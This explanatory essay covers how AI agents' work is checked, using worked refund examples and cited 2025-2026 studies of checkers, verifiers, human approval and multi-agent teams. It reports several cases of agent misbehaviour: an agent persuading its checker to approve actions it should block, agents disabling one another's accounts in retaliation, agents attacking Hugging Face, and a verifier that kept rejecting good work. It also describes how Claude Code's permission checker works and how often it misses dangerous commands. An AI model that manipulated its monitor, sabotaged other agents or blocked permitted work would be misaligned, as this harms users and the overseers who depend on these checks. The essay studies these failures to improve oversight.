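Suppose an agent makes 1,000 refund decisions and gets 100 wrong. If a second agent checks every decision and catches 80 per cent of the errors, 20 remain. But if half of the errors come from blind spots that the two agents share, the checker misses all 50 of those and catches 40 of the other 50, so 60 remain. The checker also rejects 5 per cent of the 900 correct decisions, so with the shared blind spots, 45 of its 85 objections are mistaken.

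### Who checks

A weaker checker can be the better choice if it shares no blind spots with the agent. If the agent makes 100 errors, a checker like this that catches 60 per cent of them leaves 40, compared with 60 for a stronger checker that shares the agent's blind spots.

The weaker outsider would also catch more errors as a second checker. It would reduce the 60 remaining errors to 24, while another copy of the first checker would reduce them only to 52. If the second checker raises false alarms as often as the first, either choice would nearly double the number of good decisions sent back, from 45 to 88.

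A proof may still be wrong even if a checker finds no flaw in it. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which describes tools for economists who develop theories with AI agents, warns that a flawed step would go undetected if the agent that proposed it and the checker both accepted it. A developer can look for such shared blind spots by testing which known errors get past both.

### What the checker may see

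An agent can persuade its checker to approve actions it should block. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a checker for Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Before the agent does anything risky, such as deleting files outside its project, a second model decides whether the user authorised it. This model reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier commands. In tests, it did worse when it could read those too. When it read only the commands, it missed the fewest dangerous ones, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

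A checker can also have too little information. In *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026) tested a checker on an agent handling simulated customer service for a shop. The checker ran on the same model as the agent, read at most the last eight messages, and couldn't look at the shop's database. It rejected 83 of 137 wrong results (61 per cent) and 16 of 92 right ones (17 per cent). Such a checker has to guess from the conversation whether the agent changed the right order. It would probably do better if it saw the customer's request, the agent's actions and the database, but not the agent's justification for its actions.

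### Committing to a view first

Suppose the company adds a second checker whose errors are unrelated to the first one's, and neither shares the agent's blind spots. If the second checker judges each decision before reading the first one's verdict, the two together miss 4 of the 100 errors. If it reads the verdict first and half the time accepts it without judging the decision itself, they miss 12.

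Having agents commit to an answer first isn't enough when each knows only some of the facts. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, while facts that only one agent knew pointed to the right one. After a discussion and a vote, groups built on Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, and groups built on other models only 17 to 36 per cent. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right.

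A vote without discussion would probably have failed too, because most of what each agent knew supported the wrong answer. It might help if each agent wrote down its verdict and the facts behind it before reading what the others had written, though the experiment didn't test this.

### Testing claims against the world

Suppose 30 of the 50 shared errors are refunds larger than the customer paid. Both agents may overlook them, but a program that compares each refund with the payment will catch all 30, which halves the remaining errors.

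Programs that check answers can also be faulty, especially when a model writes them. *VerifierBench* (2026), a test of how well models write such programs, found that some rejected every answer to their task, right or wrong. These programs produced 88 to 96 per cent of each model's false rejections. In one batch of 222 programs, about a third rejected every answer.

The cause of a false rejection determines whether trying again will help. If the 45 false alarms in the refund example are random, only about two of those decisions will fail a second time. If they come from a broken program, all 45 will fail however often the agent resubmits them. A developer can often find a broken program by testing it on an answer she knows is right.

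### The cost of false rejections

A checker that can send work back repeatedly may ruin good work. Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, describe a team in which a planner divides up a question, two searchers look for evidence, a verifier reviews it, and a summariser writes the answer. In their example, the searchers delivered their answers but the verifier kept rejecting them. Each rejection led to more revision, which can turn a successful run into a failure. They think the verifier put its own goal of accepting only answers beyond doubt ahead of the team's goal of answering the question.

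They also tested a supervisor that reviewed every handoff between agents and could add advice or demand a revision. They scored the answers from 0 to 100 by how much their wording overlapped with the correct answer.

| Supervisor | Average score | Turns per question |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5 | 9.2 |
| Untrained | 35.3 | 24.1 |
| Trained | 47.8 | 11.9 |

The trained supervisor had learned from feedback on which of its interventions improved the final answer. It intervened six times per question, compared with ten for the untrained one. These were small models answering search questions, and a more capable supervisor might need less training to avoid unnecessary interventions.

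Even a low rate of false rejections adds up over many handoffs. At 5 per cent per check, a task with ten handoffs has a 40 per cent chance of at least one false rejection.

Many real checkers reject good work more often than that. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on automatic checkers, cites a model that passed 33.6 per cent of wrong answers to mathematics problems and rejected 16.2 per cent of right ones. Another, AceMath-7B-RM, passed only 2 per cent of wrong answers but rejected 39.2 per cent of right ones. Claude Code's checker has a quick first stage that blocks anything doubtful and a slower second stage that reconsiders whatever the first blocked. The next table shows how these checkers would handle the 1,000 refund decisions if their error rates stayed the same.

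| Checker | Errors missed, out of 100 | Good decisions sent back, out of 900 |
|---|---|---|
| Worked example, no shared blind spots | 20 | 45 |
| Worked example, half the errors shared | 60 | 45 |
| Model marking mathematics | 34 | 146 |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 2 | 353 |
| Shop's checker | 39 | 157 |
| Claude Code, first stage only | 7 | 77 |
| Claude Code, both stages | 17 | 4 |

The rates come from very different tasks, so the table isn't a ranking. At these rates, adding Claude Code's second stage would lead the company to accept about 10 more errors but reject 73 fewer good decisions. That is worthwhile unless an error does more than about seven times as much harm as a false rejection. The rates for Claude Code are Anthropic's own, and its figures for missed errors come from only 52 dangerous actions. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test on deliberately ambiguous tasks, found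 a much higher miss rate.

### Stopping the work

When Claude Code's checker blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue, so a false block usually leads to one retry. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the work stops and a person takes over. The first checker in the worked example would block 125 out of 1,000 decisions, reaching the session limit of twenty after about 160.

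The timing of checks also matters. The shop's checker looked at results only after the agent had finished, when a rejection could no longer undo a refund. A company needs to check actions that are hard to reverse beforehand, but it can check reversible work less often.

Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, derive a formula for how often to check a chain of steps. In tests on GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, it correctly predicted the cheapest interval at every price of checking they tried. For a simple version, suppose that each step goes wrong 10 per cent of the time, that the check is always right, and that the agent has to redo everything since the last check if it finds an error. If a check costs as much as *c* steps, then checking every *k* steps gives an average cost per finished step of

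(*k* + *c*) / (*k* × 0.9^*k*)

If a check takes as much work as one step, checking every three steps minimizes the total work. If it takes as much work as ten steps, the best interval is six steps.

### When to ask a person

People become worse at checking when an agent asks them too often. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 per cent of the agent's requests for permission, but reject 39 per cent of the plans it shows them. In a study for the company, 1,053 paid testers each received one request to approve a clearly dangerous command. They stopped 13.6 per cent of these commands, while the automated check stopped 89 per cent. The testers stopped about 17 per cent of the commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5 per cent of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

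The testers added little to the automated check. It missed 116 of the commands, and the testers caught 6 of those. They would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the automated check's. But the testers weren't working on their own projects, and people with something to lose might pay more attention. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in showing that its automated check works.

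If people reviewed all 1,000 refund decisions as poorly as these testers, they would leave 86 errors. The company could instead ask a person to review only the checker's objections, but then nobody would see the errors the checker missed. If half the errors are shared blind spots, the checker accepts 915 decisions, 60 of them wrong. A careful reviewer who examines a random 50 of the accepted decisions can expect to find about three errors, enough to suggest that the checker is missing many.

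The priorities change when good results are rare, because losing one may be worse than wasting an expert's time on a bad one. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) considers AI-generated solutions to open scientific problems, which experts have little time to read. It recommends first limiting how many valid solutions the checker rejects, then filtering out as many bad ones as possible.

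### Separate agents, free exchange or a coordinator

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, including financial analysis, programming and planning in the game Minecraft. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and gave every arrangement the same tools and instructions and a similar computing budget. In the first kind of team, the agents worked separately and the system simply joined their answers. In the second, the agents read and challenged one another's work. In the third, a coordinator divided up the task and reviewed the results. The fourth combined a coordinator with some direct exchange between the other agents.

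| Arrangement | Success rate | Turns per task | Error spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1.0 |
| Separate agents | 37.0% | 11.4 | 17.2 |
| Free exchange | 47.7% | 26.1 | 7.8 |
| Coordinator | 46.3% | 27.7 | 4.4 |
| Coordinator with exchange | 45.2% | 44.3 | 5.1 |

The last column estimates the extra work caused by coordination failures, not how many more mistakes reached the user. The separate agents failed on 63 per cent of tasks, compared with 53.4 per cent for the single agent, which is about 1.2 times as many failures, not 17 times. Error spread did not significantly predict success once the researchers allowed for other differences. Nobody compared the separate agents' answers or put them to a vote, so their poor results are stronger evidence against pooling unchecked work than against keeping agents separate.

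Results varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. In financial analysis, a coordinator raised the success rate from 34.9 to 63.1 per cent. One agent could read the news about a company while another went through its official filings and a third looked at its operations. In Minecraft, where each step depended on the last, the single agent succeeded 56.8 per cent of the time and the best kind of team only 34.6 per cent. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the materials and made it. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the materials, although neither job needed its own agent.

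### Keeping agents apart or letting them talk

Agents need to communicate to correct one another, but communication can also spread a mistake, as it did among the agents that attacked Hugging Face. It can also lead agents to give up a good alternative too soon, as it sometimes did with the scientists in Zollman's models.

Keeping agents separate doesn't make them more independent than they already are. When Anthropic started 30 copies of a model at once to build a game, 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. Agents that don't know about one another can also come into conflict. In another experiment, three agents each had to rewrite the same program in a different language. They mistook one another's work for sabotage and retaliated, for example by disabling one another's accounts. In many of the runs that ended in a truce, the agents explained their conflicting instructions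 to one another and asked a person to decide.

Anthropic also compared the two approaches in a search for security flaws in software. A team of 45 agents that shared a forum and reviewed one another's findings found 266 flaws, using 27 million tokens. Agents working separately found 21, using 6.5 million. These totals overstate the team's advantage, because about half of its finds were in places where the separate agents had not been told to look. Where both searched, they found a comparable number of flaws per token. Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, so a company that could afford it would gain by running both.

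Working separately suits a search for flaws like this one, because a flaw that one agent finds still counts if the others missed it. It also suits estimates, provided the agents' errors differ enough to cancel out. Conferring is better when the agents have different facts, or when one agent can spot its mistake by reading another's reasoning. A coordinator helps most with work that divides into parts, like the financial analysis.

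In many jobs, agents can first work separately and record their answers and evidence, then read one another's and revise. If the system keeps the first answers, a developer can later tell whether the agents agreed before they saw one another's work or only afterwards, when their agreement is weaker evidence.

### The case for a single agent

Checks become less valuable as the agent improves. Suppose better training and testing reduce the errors in the refund example from 100 to 10. The checker that shares half of the agent's blind spots now catches 4 of them but also sends back about 50 good decisions. If the agent then changes one in ten of those good decisions to a wrong one, the check adds 5 errors and removes at most 4.

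*HALLMARK* (2026), a test of tools that detect false citations, reaches a similar conclusion. Checking with a language model costs about a hundred times as much as checking with simple programs, and is worthwhile only in narrow cases, such as when many citations are false or a person will sort out the false alarms.

Kim, Gu and colleagues found that adding agents tended to make results worse once a single agent could do more than about 45 per cent of the tasks. This is the best supported of their findings, though the exact threshold may not hold for newer models. The finding is also limited to teams that share a fixed budget, so a company willing to pay for more computing might still benefit from a team.

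It may be better to spend money on preventing errors than on checking for them. Zhang and colleagues found that agents succeeded 7.2 percentage points more often with a plan written for the task than with the same number of shuffled words from the shop's policy, though the uncertainty is large (90 per cent interval about 1 to 13 points). They then estimated what the plan and the checker were worth per task, under various assumptions about the value of a success. If accepting a wrong result costs $2, the plan is worth $1.97 and the checker $1.53. If it costs $200, the plan is worth $35 and the checker $97. These estimates leave out the cost of holding up good results, which would lower the checker's value.

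A company can therefore reasonably rely on a single well-tested agent when errors are rare, minor and easy to reverse. It can still run inexpensive automated checks on every decision and have a person review a random sample. The case for relying on one agent is weaker when a single undetected error could be disastrous, because testing covers only the situations that testers think of, and few would have thought to ask Claudius for a contract to buy onions.
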